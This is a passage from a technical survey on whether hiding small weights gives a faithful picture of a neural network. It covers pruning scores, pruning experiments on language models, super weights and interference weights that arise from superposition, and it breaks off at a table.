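Rescaling the sending unit also leaves the contribution w × x unchanged, because the input grows by the same factor as the weight shrinks. Rescaling the receiving unit multiplies all its incoming contributions by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same when they are compared only within that unit, as Sun and colleagues do. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) similarly shows that, for whole units, rescaling changes the variance of a unit's activation, but not that variance multiplied by the sum of the unit's squared outgoing weights.

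### Small weights add up

Suppose a unit has one weight of 2.0 and a hundred weights of magnitude 0.1, and every input is 1. A diagram that hides weights with magnitudes below 0.5 shows only one connection. If the hundred small weights are all positive, they contribute 10 in total, and the visible connection supplies only a sixth of the unit's total input. If their signs are random, most of their contributions cancel, typically leaving a sum of magnitude about √100 × 0.1 = 1, so the visible connection usually contributes more than the hidden ones combined.

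If n hidden contributions of size s have the same sign, they add up to ns. If their signs are random, they add up to about √n × s. The gap widens with the size of the layer. Ten thousand contributions of 0.01 add up to 100 in the first case and about 1 in the second.

A unit that measures the average brightness of a 28 by 28 image needs 784 weights of 1/784, or about 0.0013 each. Almost any cut-off would hide all of them, and the unit would appear to have no inputs, although it computes something simple. The measure based on squared weights would not have revealed this problem, because it assumes independent inputs, which correspond to the case of random signs.

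Training gives some reason to expect the effects of small weights to add up rather than cancel. When a network learns from one example by ordinary gradient descent, each of a unit's incoming weights changes in proportion to its own input. A weight with an input of 1 might rise by 0.01, while one with an input of −1 falls by 0.01. Each change adds 0.01 to the unit's sum for that example, so 100 connections add 1.0, compared with about 0.1 if the signs of the changes were random. Updates from other examples mix with these, so some effects still cancel, but learning can work through many small changes that no cut-off would pick out.

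### Scoring a weight by its effect on the loss

A unit's sum is only a step on the way to the output, and some sums matter far more than others. Le Cun, Denker and Solla's *Optimal Brain Damage* scores weights by the loss itself. Instead of running the network again without each weight, they estimated the result from the shape of the loss around the trained weights. If the weights change by small amounts δu, the loss E changes by

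δE = Σ gᵢδuᵢ + ½ Σ hᵢᵢδuᵢ² + ½ Σ hᵢⱼδuᵢδuⱼ + higher-order terms

Here gᵢ is the slope of the loss as weight i changes, and hᵢᵢ is its curvature, which measures how quickly the slope changes. The third sum runs over pairs of different weights, and hᵢⱼ measures how much the effect of changing one depends on the other. The table of all h values is the Hessian matrix.

Le Cun and colleagues simplify this in three ways. They assume that training has reached a minimum, where every slope is zero. They ignore the pairs, and they ignore the higher-order terms. Deleting a weight u means changing it by −u, which leaves

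saliency = ½ × h × u²

A weight of 0.3 with a curvature of 10 scores ½ × 10 × 0.09 = 0.45. A weight of 1.0 with a curvature of 0.1 scores ½ × 0.1 × 1 = 0.05. The smaller weight is nine times as important, and any cut-off between 0.3 and 1.0 hides it while showing the other. If all the curvatures were equal, ranking weights by score would give the same order as ranking them by magnitude.

For an ordinary connection, the curvature on each example is the square of the input times c, the curvature of the loss with respect to the receiving unit's sum. The saliency is therefore the average of ½ × c × (w × x)² over the examples, so it also depends on the contribution w × x. With c = 1, the weight of 0.3 with an input of 20 has a saliency of 18, and the weight of 2.0 with an input of 1 has a saliency of 2.

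Gonon and colleagues prove that rescaling does not change the score. When rescaling shrinks the weight from 0.3 to 0.03, its curvature rises from 10 to 1,000, so the score is still ½ × 1,000 × 0.03² = 0.45. Curvature alone does change under rescaling, a weakness that *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) notes in some measures based on the Hessian.

Computing the curvatures takes about as much work as computing the slopes used in training. Le Cun and colleagues compared the sum of the deleted parameters' saliencies with the actual rise in the loss in their digit network of 2,578 parameters. The two agreed well for up to about 800 deletions, but beyond that the loss rose faster than predicted, partly because interactions between pairs of parameters, which the saliencies ignore, began to matter.

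The hundred small weights show how wrong a prediction can be when it ignores interactions between pairs of weights. If the loss is half the squared error in the unit's sum, every curvature is 1 and each weight of 0.1 has a saliency of 0.005. The predicted increase in loss from deleting all hundred is therefore 0.5, which is correct on average if their signs are random. If the signs agree, the sum is off by 10 and the loss rises by 50, a hundred times the prediction. The problem remains in current work. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), which uses pruning to analyse a language model, warns that two weights with small individual scores may have a large joint effect, and that two with large scores may be partly redundant.

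Le Cun and colleagues also charted the saliencies of all 10,000 parameters in an earlier digit-recognition network and found, to their surprise, that several large groups were expendable. They removed an entire layer, which halved the number of parameters, and the network misclassified slightly fewer test digits than before.

The assumption that the slopes are zero often fails, because many networks are not trained all the way to a minimum. Laurent, Ballas and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning*, put the slope back into the formula. They removed nearly 99 percent of the weights of a digit classifier in many small steps, recalculating the scores at each step but not retraining. At the best settings for each method, the error rate rose by 72 percentage points when they removed weights by magnitude, 65 when they used the original saliency, and 15 when they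 used slope and curvature together. After retraining, the increases were only 2.4, 2.0 and 1.9 points, so the choice of score may matter little to an engineer who retrains the pruned network. Display filtering involves no retraining, so the large difference before retraining is the relevant one.

The slope matters in language models too. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (*Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, 2026) multiplied each weight by its slope and set the weights with the most extreme products to zero. Deleting about 1,500 weights this way from a model with three billion parameters brought scores close to zero on most of their tests of coding, mathematics and common sense. Deleting the same number chosen by size alone, or by slope alone, caused no such collapse. The curvature score is also still in use. Jang, Lee and colleagues (*Hidden in Plain Sight*,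 2026) apply it to models with billions of parameters, estimating each curvature from the squared slopes that training already tracks.

### What if the other weights can adjust?

Hassibi and Stork's method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, keeps the pairs that Le Cun and colleagues dropped. It deletes one weight and lets all the others move to limit the damage. In mathematical terms, it looks for the changes δw that minimize ½ δwᵀHδw, where H is the full Hessian, on the condition that weight q ends at zero. The solution is

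δw = −(w_q / [H⁻¹]_qq) × (column q of H⁻¹)

saliency = w_q² / (2[H⁻¹]_qq)

where H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian and [H⁻¹]_qq is its diagonal entry for the deleted weight.

If two weights of 1.0 have nearly identical inputs, each might have a curvature of 1 and the pair an off-diagonal Hessian entry of 0.9. Optimal Brain Damage gives each weight a saliency of 0.5. The diagonal entries of the inverse Hessian are 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26, so Optimal Brain Surgeon gives each a saliency of only 0.095. It deletes one weight and raises the other from 1.0 to 1.9, which makes up for most of the deleted weight's contribution. If the Hessian's off-diagonal entries are all zero, the two methods give the same scores.

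Hassibi and Stork compared the methods on the nine-weight XOR network in which deleting the smallest weight does damage that retraining can't repair. Three of the nine weights are biases, treated as connections from a unit that is always on. Magnitude pruning selected the output unit's bias for deletion. Optimal Brain Damage selected the weight from the second input to the second hidden unit, and retraining couldn't repair that damage either. Optimal Brain Surgeon selected the second hidden unit's bias and adjusted the other eight weights, which brought the error to zero without retraining. From other random starting weights, only Optimal Brain Surgeon selected the right weight every time.

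A network this small has almost no weights it can lose, so the test can't show how often cutting by magnitude would remove the wrong weights from a large one. But it does show that considering each weight's curvature separately isn't enough. The Hessian had many large off-diagonal entries, as it did in every other problem Hassibi and Stork examined.

They also tried the MONK's problems, three artificial classification tasks built from logical rules. They compared their results with those of networks that other researchers had trained using a penalty on large weights.

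| Task | Weights in the comparison network | Weights after Optimal Brain Surgeon | Test accuracy of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONK 1 | 58 | 14 | 100% |
| MONK 2 | 39 | 15 | 100% |
| MONK 3 | 39 | 4 | 97.2% |

Networks with 4 to 15 weights are easy to draw in full, and Hassibi and Stork say that existing methods could recover the original logical rules from them. Hassibi and Stork don't report how many weights pruning by magnitude would have needed to keep on these tasks, so the results show how small the networks can be but not how much of the reduction comes from the better score.

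The adjustment is a problem for someone who wants to draw a network rather than shrink it. A low score from Optimal Brain Surgeon means that the other weights could replace this one, even if the network is using it now. In the example with two nearly identical inputs, each connection contributes half of the effect, so a picture that omitted one because of its score of 0.095 would misrepresent the current network. Optimal Brain Damage estimates the effect of removing a weight while the others stay fixed, which is closer to what a reader of the picture needs to know.

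The full method also requires a lot of computation, because the Hessian has an entry for every pair of parameters, or about 700 million entries even for the small digit classifier described earlier. SparseGPT, a pruning method for language models, makes the calculation manageable by treating one layer at a time and aiming to preserve that layer's output instead of the loss. Sun and colleagues show that SparseGPT's score reduces to their own, |w| × ‖x‖, if you drop the terms for pairs of different weights and a small stabilizing term. They describe their score as Optimal Brain Damage applied to each unit separately.

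### When magnitude is a good guide

If ½ × c × (w × x)² measures a connection's importance, ranking connections by the magnitude of their weights gives the right order when c and x are about the same for all of them.

In the first layer, one can easily make the inputs comparable by rescaling the data before training, as the ecologists did. Deeper in the network, one has to check the inputs, but this takes little computation. Sun and colleagues estimated the size of every input in a language model from 128 passages of text. Samal, Loers and colleagues (2022) note in *Opportunities and challenges in interpretable deep learning for drug sensitivity prediction* that a connection can have a large weight but rarely be active, so the check should cover how often an input is present as well as how large it gets.

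Similar curvature is harder to guarantee across a whole network, because the loss may be very sensitive to one unit and insensitive to another. But connections into the same unit share the same c on every example, so magnitude is a safer guide to which of a unit's inputs matter most than to which connections matter most in the whole network.

The remaining condition is that the large weights should cancel little and the small ones should accumulate little. In the four-weight unit with every input at 1, the hidden weights 0.3 and 0.1 matter so much only because 2.0 and −1.5 mostly cancel. If the second weight were 1.5 instead, the sum would be 3.9, and the two hidden weights would contribute only about a tenth of it.

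## What does a network lose when its small weights are removed?

The direct way to test a cut-off is to set every weight below it to zero and run the network again. This shows whether the weights still shown are enough to produce the network's behaviour on the examples tested. Pruning researchers have removed small weights this way many times, but they usually retrain the network before measuring its accuracy.

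### Retraining hides the damage

Retraining let Han and colleagues shrink AlexNet as much as they did without losing accuracy, and cut VGG-16, another image classifier, to a thirteenth of its size. Without retraining, they could remove only about half of AlexNet's connections without hurting accuracy, which was already falling by the time a third were left. Retraining AlexNet took 173 hours, compared with 75 for the original training, so the pruned network had ample time to learn other ways of doing what the deleted weights had done.

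Laurent and colleagues removed about 96 percent of the weights of VGG11, a smaller relative of VGG-16, by magnitude. Before retraining, the training loss rose by 1.84. The network sorts small photographs into ten classes, and giving each class equal probability would produce a loss of 2.30, so the removal raised the loss most of the way to that level. After retraining, the error rate was 0.2 percentage points above the original 10.2 percent.

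The damage just after the cut was also a poor predictor of how well a network would recover. In two image classifiers, the rank correlation between the initial damage and the final error was 0.27 and 0.20, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. When Laurent and colleagues deleted weights at random, the same classifiers stayed at 90 percent error even after retraining, the rate expected from guessing. A network that keeps its large weights can therefore recover through retraining, but a diagram of the original network with its small weights hidden shows the large weights before they have adjusted to the loss.

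*The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018) can look like better support for hiding small weights. It proposed that a randomly initialized network contains a much smaller subnetwork that could learn the task equally well if trained alone. To find one, Frankle and Carbin trained a network, removed the smallest weights in each layer, reset the remaining weights to their random starting values, and trained again, repeating this over many rounds. In a digit classifier with 266,000 weights, a subnetwork with 21 percent of the weights learned faster and was more accurate than the full network. One with 3.6 percent did about as well as the full network.

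The starting values mattered as much as the choice of connections. When Frankle and Carbin gave the surviving connections new random starting values, accuracy dropped below the original network's once only 21 percent of the weights were left, compared with 2.9 percent when they kept the old starting values.

The experiment uses the size of the trained weights to choose the subnetwork, but then discards their values, which are what a diagram shows. It shows that these connections could have learned the task, but not whether the full network relies on them alone. Frankle and Carbin suggested that ordinary training finds and trains such a subnetwork inside the full one, though they called this an untested conjecture. If true, it would come much closer to justifying a diagram that hides the small weights. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that later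 work has supported the main hypothesis and lists efficiency and scale among the open problems.

### Cutting language models without retraining

Retraining a large language model is so expensive that researchers often prune one without retraining it. These experiments are a much fairer test of a display filter, which also leaves the remaining weights unchanged. Frantar and Alistarh (2023) found in *SparseGPT* that OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion parameters, kept its accuracy only until they had removed the smallest 10 percent of its weights. Its accuracy collapsed completely when they removed more than 30 percent.

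The usual measure of damage is perplexity, or how uncertain a model is about the next token (a word or a piece of one). A model with a perplexity of 6 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens. Sun and colleagues compared three ways of choosing which weights to remove: magnitude, SparseGPT, and their own score |w| × ‖x‖, which they call Wanda. The table shows some of their results on Wikipedia text.

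| Model | Density | Full model | Magnitude | SparseGPT | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 90% | 8.59 | 127.76 | 8.59 | 8.59 |
| OPT-13B | 80% | 10.13 | about 9,000 | 10.10 | 10.07 |
| LLaMA-65B | 50% | 3.56 | 5.90 | 4.57 | 4.57 |
| LLaMA-7B | 50% | 5.68 | 17.29 | 7.22 | 7.26 |
| LLaMA-7B | 40% | 5.68 | about 600 | 10.51 | 10.66 |
| LLaMA-7B | 20% | 5.68 | about 100,000 | about 200 | about 5,000 |

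The Pythia result is the most troubling for anyone who hides small weights. Deleting the smallest tenth of the weights raised the perplexity from 8.59 to 128, even though a picture without them is nearly complete when measured by the sum of squares. If the weights follow a bell curve, the smallest tenth account for only about 0.05 percent of that sum. Deleting the same number of weights by Wanda's score did no measurable harm, so Pythia has many weights it doesn't need, but they aren't simply the smallest ones. This is probably because some small weights multiply very large inputs.

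Models differ widely in how many small weights they can lose. LLaMA-65B still predicted text fairly well after losing the smallest half of its weights, while OPT-13B failed after losing the smallest fifth. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) cites earlier work by Jaiswal and colleagues in which pretrained transformers could lose the smallest 30 to 50 percent of their weights without retraining before performance fell sharply. A cut-off that is safe for one model is therefore weak evidence of what is safe for another, even if both keep the same fraction of their weights.

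Wanda leaves the surviving weights unchanged, so the pruned model computes exactly what a reader would compute from a picture with the same connections hidden. SparseGPT instead works through each weight matrix column by column and, after deleting a weight, adjusts the weights further along the same row to compensate. At 50 percent density this adjustment hardly helped, so a display can hide about half of the weights and the rest, if well chosen, will preserve most of the model's performance without being changed.

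*Thanos* (Ilin and Richtarik, 2025) builds on the same two ideas. It uses Wanda's score to choose which weights to remove, but adjusts the remaining weights for several removals at once, because the effects of separate removals don't simply add up. The paper also shows that when only one weight is removed and the others stay fixed, removing the one with the lowest Wanda score changes the layer's output least. A picture leaves the remaining weights fixed, but it hides millions of weights at once, so this result covers only part of the problem.

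By 2025, the weakness of magnitude pruning was widely recognized. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes it as effective for smaller networks but poor on large ones. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), on compressing a Polish language model, still ranks the pruning method Wanda well above magnitude pruning and close to SparseGPT, another pruning method.

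Someone who has only the weights can still improve on a single cut-off by changing which weights compete with each other. Sun and colleagues removed half of LLaMA-7B's weights by magnitude in several ways:

- Comparing all the weights in a layer gave a perplexity of 17.29.
- Comparing the weights that enter each unit gave 13.41.
- Comparing the weights that leave each unit gave 8.86.

In the last case, all the competing weights carry the same signal, so its size doesn't affect their ranking, and magnitude and Wanda agree. Every unit also keeps half of its outgoing connections, so a very large signal is always passed on. For a diagram of a language model, this favours keeping each unit's strongest outgoing lines over the more common rule of keeping its strongest incoming ones. It is unknown whether the advantage holds at the densities people actually draw, and grouping can work differently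 in other kinds of network. In the image classifiers that Sun and colleagues tried, comparing the weights that enter each unit was slightly worse than comparing all the weights in a layer.

### What an average can conceal

When Sun and colleagues removed half the weights of LLaMA-2-70B with Wanda, its average accuracy on seven tasks fell only from 67.08 to 67.03 percent, but its perplexity rose from 3.12 to 3.98. In these tasks the model chooses among given answers, so its choice counts as correct as long as it scores the right answer highest, even if the margin shrinks.

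Harder tests can reveal more damage. LLaMA-2-7B lost 3.5 points on the seven tasks when Wanda removed half its weights, but 12.8 points on MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options each. When the weights were chosen by magnitude instead, the model lost 8.6 points on the seven tasks and 19.9 on MMLU. Its MMLU score fell to 32 percent, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing.

This fits the "Junk DNA" hypothesis, which holds that small weights carry what hard tasks need. But the comparison is confounded, because MMLU also requires more specialized knowledge than the other tasks and includes worked examples in the prompt, and because Wanda also removes some weights that aren't small. Difficulty may also be the wrong way to sort tasks. *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models* (2025) recommends removing less than 40 percent of a model used for question answering but allows 60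 to 70 percent for one used mainly for reasoning. That advice is based on several kinds of pruning, including the removal of whole layers, so it doesn't show what small weights in particular do.

In the most detailed study of uneven losses, *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) used a classifier that sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. They trained 30 copies at each of several pruning levels, gradually removing small weights during training. With 90 percent of the weights removed, average accuracy fell only from 76.7 to 72.6 percent, but accuracy on 637 of the classes changed by significantly more or less than the average. The losses were larger than the gains and concentrated in fewer classes.

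Hooker and colleagues then looked for images on which the pruned networks' most common answer differed from that of the full networks. At 90 percent pruning they found 5,136, about a tenth of the test set. The full networks classified only 40 percent of these images correctly, compared with 77 percent overall. Volunteers who examined a sample judged that 44 percent of the affected images required a fine distinction, such as rock crab against fiddler crab, compared with 9 percent of the others. The affected images were also more likely to show several objects or to have a wrong or inadequate label, so some of the "forgetting" consists of changed answers on images that had no clearly correct answer.

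Part of the effect of removing weights is probably chance. Rounding the weights to 16 bits barely changed average accuracy, but it changed the most common answer on 2,019 images, almost as many as the 2,193 changed by removing half the weights. Chance is a less likely explanation for the class results. A test at the 5 percent level would flag about 50 of 1,000 classes by chance. It flagged 58 after rounding, 170 after removing half the weights and 637 after removing 90 percent.

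These losses remained even though the networks could adapt as they lost weights. Hooker and colleagues showed that a network with few connections can match a full one on average and still behave differently on particular kinds of input. They compared separately trained networks, so they didn't show that a full network uses its small weights to handle unusual images.

### Can one weight be critical?

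A few weights can matter far more than their size suggests. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) deleted a single weight from LLaMA-7B, and the model began producing gibberish. Perplexity rose from 5.67 to 1,211, and average accuracy on a set of standard tasks fell from 70 to 35 percent. When they kept this weight and deleted the 7,000 largest other weights, some of them larger than it, perplexity rose only to 6.08.

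They call such a parameter a super weight. Most of the models they examined had no more than three, and none had more than six. In LLaMA-7B, the super weight sits in an early layer, where it multiplies an input that is already unusually large. This produces an enormous activation, which the model's skip connections carry unchanged to later layers. The activation has the same size and position whatever the input text.

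Without the super weight, the model becomes more likely to predict common words and punctuation. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81 percent, while the damaged model's top prediction was "the", at 9 percent. When Yu and colleagues deleted the super weight but restored the large activation it normally produces, the model regained just over two fifths of its lost accuracy, so the weight must also affect accuracy in other ways.

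Subramanian and colleagues write that the harm from pruning super weights "does not universally apply to all LLMs", but their experiments support a narrower claim. In five models they deleted the weights that Yu and colleagues had identified, and all five performed much worse. Perplexity in OLMo-1B, for example, rose from 13 to nearly 48,000. In five other models they deleted the two largest weights, which had no measurable effect.

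But Yu and colleagues find super weights by their effect on activations, not by their size. They run a prompt through the model, find the layer where a huge activation first appears, and trace it to the weight responsible. Subramanian and colleagues didn't do this for the five unaffected models, so their test may have missed super weights in them. They acknowledge that large magnitude isn't enough to identify a super weight. One of the unaffected models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, is a close relative of Meta-Llama-3-8B, which collapsed when they deleted three weights found by tracing activations. The evidence therefore counts against using magnitude to find critical weights, but it doesn't show how many models have them.

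Their training experiments, much like Laurent and colleagues' results, showed that a weight's importance to the network differs from its usefulness in further training. Training only the 4,096 top-ranked weights of OLMo-1B lowered its accuracy from 61 to 26 percent, which is about the level of guessing. Training 4,096 random weights in the same layers raised it to 64 percent, though they ran this comparison only once.

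Removing a few larger parts of a network can also damage it. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, called experts. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing a very small set of experts sharply lowers the quality of the output, especially in mathematical reasoning.

A diagram of LLaMA-7B with a low enough cut-off would include the super weight, but as one line among thousands. Some of the other lines would be thicker, though most of those would represent dispensable weights. Deleting 7,000 of the largest weights did far less harm than deleting the smallest half, which contains more than three billion weights that almost any diagram would leave out.

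### From a pruned network to a diagram

A diagram that shows only one percent of a language model's weights almost certainly leaves out weights the model needs to work. LLaMA-7B was useless with 20 percent of its weights under every method in the table, including the one that adjusts the remaining weights to compensate. With 50 percent, it still worked reasonably well if the weights were chosen well, but a diagram of those weights would have more than three billion lines, far too many for a person to read.

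These results are harder to apply to diagrams of a single unit or a single behaviour. The experiments pruned every layer at once, so errors in one layer distorted the inputs to the next. A diagram of one unit's inputs hides weights in only one place, so it might leave out far more than half of them and still describe that unit well. The network's overall perplexity can't show how well a diagram describes one unit.

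The damage from pruning can also exaggerate how much a reader misses when weights are hidden. LLaMA-7B has a huge activation that is the same for every text, so it works largely like a bias. Removing it wrecks the model, but a reader who knew its value could ignore the connection that produces it and miss much less than that damage suggests.

Good average accuracy after pruning can be misleading, because a classifier could lose the ability to tell rock crabs from fiddler crabs while its accuracy over all thousand classes stayed almost the same. If a diagram is supposed to explain how the classifier tells those two apart, the relevant test is whether the connections it shows can still separate them.

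## Why can a large weight mislead the reader?

LLaMA-7B still works without thousands of its largest weights. Researchers also find large but useless connections when they replace a network's units with features that are easier to name. The main explanation is that networks store more features than they have units, so features have to share units, and this sharing creates connections that serve no purpose.

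### More features than dimensions

A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, such as whether a text is in French. Pictures would be easy to read if each unit stood for one feature, but Voss and colleagues found many units in InceptionV1 that are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features.

Superposition would explain them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for networks that represent more features than they have dimensions. A layer with 256 units outputs 256 numbers, so it has 256 dimensions. In the usual model of superposition, each feature has its own direction in that space, and the layer's output is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature. Only 256 directions can be at right angles to one another. If the layer holds a 257th feature, some directions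 must overlap, and a later layer that reads one feature also picks up an unwanted signal from another, called interference.

A network can tolerate interference when features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs. Suppose a single number has to carry two features whose values are never negative. The network can store the first as a positive number and the second as a negative one. Applying a ReLU to the number recovers the first feature, and applying another to the number with its sign flipped recovers the second. Both results are exact unless the two features are present at once. If each feature appears independently on one input in fifty, they coincide on only one input in 2,500. The ReLUs are essential because, as Shi and colleagues note, a purely linear readout would miss at least half of the variation in each feature.

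### Three features in two dimensions

Three features fit into two dimensions with the least crowding if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0)

w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)

w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Suppose the network's only task is to pass each feature on unchanged, and the next layer reads each feature along the same direction that stores it. We then find the virtual weight between two features by multiplying their matching coordinates and adding the products. The weight from feature 1 to itself is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1, and the weight from feature 1 to feature 2 is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5.

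| | To feature 1 | To feature 2 | To feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From feature 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| From feature 2 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| From feature 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

The three features are unrelated, yet each pair has a connection half as strong as the useful ones. When only feature 1 is present, with a value of 1, the three sums are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The ReLU turns the negative sums into zero, so the accidental weights don't affect the output. When features 1 and 2 are both present, each with a value of 1, each of their sums is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, half the correct value.

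It helps that the accidental weights are negative. Two directions only 60 degrees apart would have a virtual weight of +0.5, so feature 1 alone would produce a false signal of 0.5 for feature 2, which a ReLU lets through. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) describes positive overlap as the harmful kind, because false activations become more likely as it grows.

A cut-off of 0.6 would leave only the useful weights in this picture, but it works because they are all the same size. Suppose the network should pass on feature 3 at only 0.3 of its strength, so the next layer reads it along a direction 0.3 times as long. The useful weight for feature 3 drops to 0.3, while four of the accidental weights are still −0.5. Any cut-off low enough to show the useful weight also shows those four.

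### Why training can't remove them all

Training can't set each unwanted weight to zero on its own, because six numbers, two coordinates for each of three directions, determine all nine virtual weights.

There is also a limit on how small the accidental weights can get. For n directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the squares of the n × n virtual weights add up to at least n²/m. With three features in two dimensions, the minimum is 4.5. The three useful weights contribute 3, so the squares of the other six must add up to at least 1.5. Six weights of −0.5 reach this minimum.

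For 4,096 directions in 256 dimensions, the same calculation puts the typical size of an accidental weight (the square root of the average square) at 0.06 or more, compared with 1 for each useful weight. But each feature has 4,095 accidental weights. If they follow a bell curve, the largest is usually about 3.6 times the typical size, or 0.22, and it ranks above any useful weight smaller than that. The largest accidental weights are therefore likely to appear in a list of a feature's strongest connections.

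Chris Olah described a more general case in *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, a set of short research notes from the AI company Anthropic. If features overlap in two neighbouring layers, the connections between those layers overlap too, which he called weight superposition. The overlap between two connections is the overlap of their source features multiplied by the overlap of their target features. Suppose each layer stores three features at 120 degrees to one another, and the only useful connection, with weight 1, runs from the first feature in one layer to the first feature in the next. The other eight connections between features then get accidental weights. For example, the connection from the first feature to the second gets 1 × (−0.5) = −0.5, and the one from the second to the second gets (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25.

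Some of this overlap can help. If the network also needs connections of weight 1 from the second feature to the second and from the third to the third, each adds 0.25 to the first connection, which rises to 1.5. Olah noted that weights can apparently reinforce each other, while overlap between features had always seemed harmful. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) has since found that overlap between features can also be useful if the features are strongly correlated. For example, if texts about skiing usually mention snow, a positive weight from skiing to snow adds correct information, even if it exists only because the two features share space. So one has to measure what a weight does to find out whether it is useless.

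### A toy network with known answers

Olah and colleagues came to this problem through *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), which extracted features from a one-layer transformer language model. One feature was for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. It had strong connections to the right output tokens, but some of its connections to unrelated tokens were as large as some of the right ones. To study this overlap, Olah and colleagues wanted a network in which they knew which connections should exist.

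The first toy network was trained to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Each feature was present on 2 percent of the inputs. Two training runs from different random seeds both produced clearly positive useful weights, but the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other. However, this network didn't show the overlap in size between useful and interference weights that made the base64 feature hard to read.

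The second network had a harder task. It had to imitate the calculation

y = ReLU(Ax + v)

where x holds 128 input features, v is −0.1 for every output, and the matrix A holds the true connections. Olah and colleagues divided the features into eight blocks of 16 and allowed connections only within a block, where about one in ten was nonzero. That makes roughly 205 true connections out of 16,384 possible ones. The network had to pass everything through 16 dimensions:

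h = W_down x

y′ = ReLU(W_up h + b)

The virtual weights are the entries of U = W_up W_down. In this toy network, the real and interference weights overlapped strongly in size. Olah and colleagues had searched for settings that would produce such an overlap, and it did not persist when they trained the network to completion. The result shows that crowding can produce the overlap, but it is weak evidence about how common the overlap is.

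One possible definition of an interference weight compares each virtual weight with an ideal weight, the value it would have if training could set every connection between features separately. The interference is the virtual weight minus the ideal weight. Another definition uses ΔL, the change in the loss after ablating the virtual weight. The weight is real if the loss rises, and it is an interference weight if the loss falls or stays the same.

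By both definitions, the weights of −0.5 in the three-feature example are interference, because their ideal value is zero and removing one either changes nothing or improves the output. The definitions differ for a useful weight with an ideal value of 1 and an actual value of 0.7. By the first definition it contains −0.3 of interference, while by the second the whole weight is real. Applying either definition to every weight in a large model would take too much computation. Ten million features would form 100 trillion pairs, and one would have to either optimize a weight for each pair or ablate them all in turn.

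### Four cheaper filters

Olah and colleagues therefore tried four scores that take little computation. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for them. Let U be the virtual weight, x the value of the source feature and y the activation of the target. E[ ] is an average over many examples, and 1( ) equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

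magnitude = |U|

expected attribution = U × E[x × 1(y > 0)]

target-weighted attribution = U × E[x × y] / E[y]

frequency = E[1(x > 0) × 1(y > 0)]

Expected attribution is a connection's average contribution over the examples where its target is active. Target-weighted attribution counts examples more heavily when the target is strongly active. Frequency measures how often both ends of the connection are active together, regardless of its weight.

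The table compares the scores for four invented connections. In the second and third, the target's activation is 3 on a tenth of the examples, 1 on another tenth, and 0 on the rest.

| When the source is present (value 1) | Magnitude | Expected attribution | Target-weighted attribution | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never when the target is active | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| When the target is at 3 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.375 | 0.1 |
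| When the target is at 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.1 |
| Always, with the target always at 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |

Ranking by magnitude puts the first connection at the top, although it never contributes to an active target. Ranking by frequency puts the last one at the top, although it contributes very little. Both attribution scores rank the middle two highest, but only target-weighted attribution distinguishes between them. However, neither attribution score gives credit to a negative connection that works by switching its target off, because the target is inactive exactly when the connection matters.

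To compare the filters, Olah and colleagues counted a weight as real if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001. They measured what share of the real weights each filter found and what share of the weights it selected were real. But some real weights matter far more than others, so they also added up the rise in loss (ΔL) for the selected weights. By that measure, the filters looked much more promising.

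Arora and colleagues rebuilt the second toy network and repeated the comparison. They left W_down at its random starting values because this reliably reproduced the behaviour Olah and colleagues had described. Two other methods far outperformed all four filters. The first, expected gradients, estimates a weight's effect from the slope of the loss at random points between fully off and fully on. The second, their own method, learns a ranking of the weights. At each training step it picks a random number of weights to keep, weakens the others, and adjusts the ranking to reduce the loss. Keeping only the top weights in this ranking gave a lower loss than the full network had, because some of the dropped weights were harmful. The learned ranking can account for how weights act together, which ablating them one at a time cannot do. But it needs a trained score for every virtual weight, and this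 network had only 16,384 of them.

### Interference in a trained language model

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson looked for interference in a network trained on real text. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens on about 98 million tokens of English and computer code. The parts of the model pass information through the residual stream, a list of 256 numbers at each position in the text that each part reads and adds to. The researchers left out the normalization steps that most transformers have so that they could multiply out the matrices along each path exactly.

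The units in the model's feed-forward layer tend to be polysemantic. Turner and colleagues therefore replaced the layer with a transcoder, a separately trained substitute with 4,096 features, most of which are inactive at any one time. The transcoder only approximates the layer's output, so they added the remaining error back in but left it out of their scores.

About 331 million virtual weights, in six families, connect tokens, positions and features without the residual stream in between. Each of the model's four attention heads (the parts that bring in information from earlier positions) has its own set of weights.

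| Connection | Virtual weights |
|---|---|
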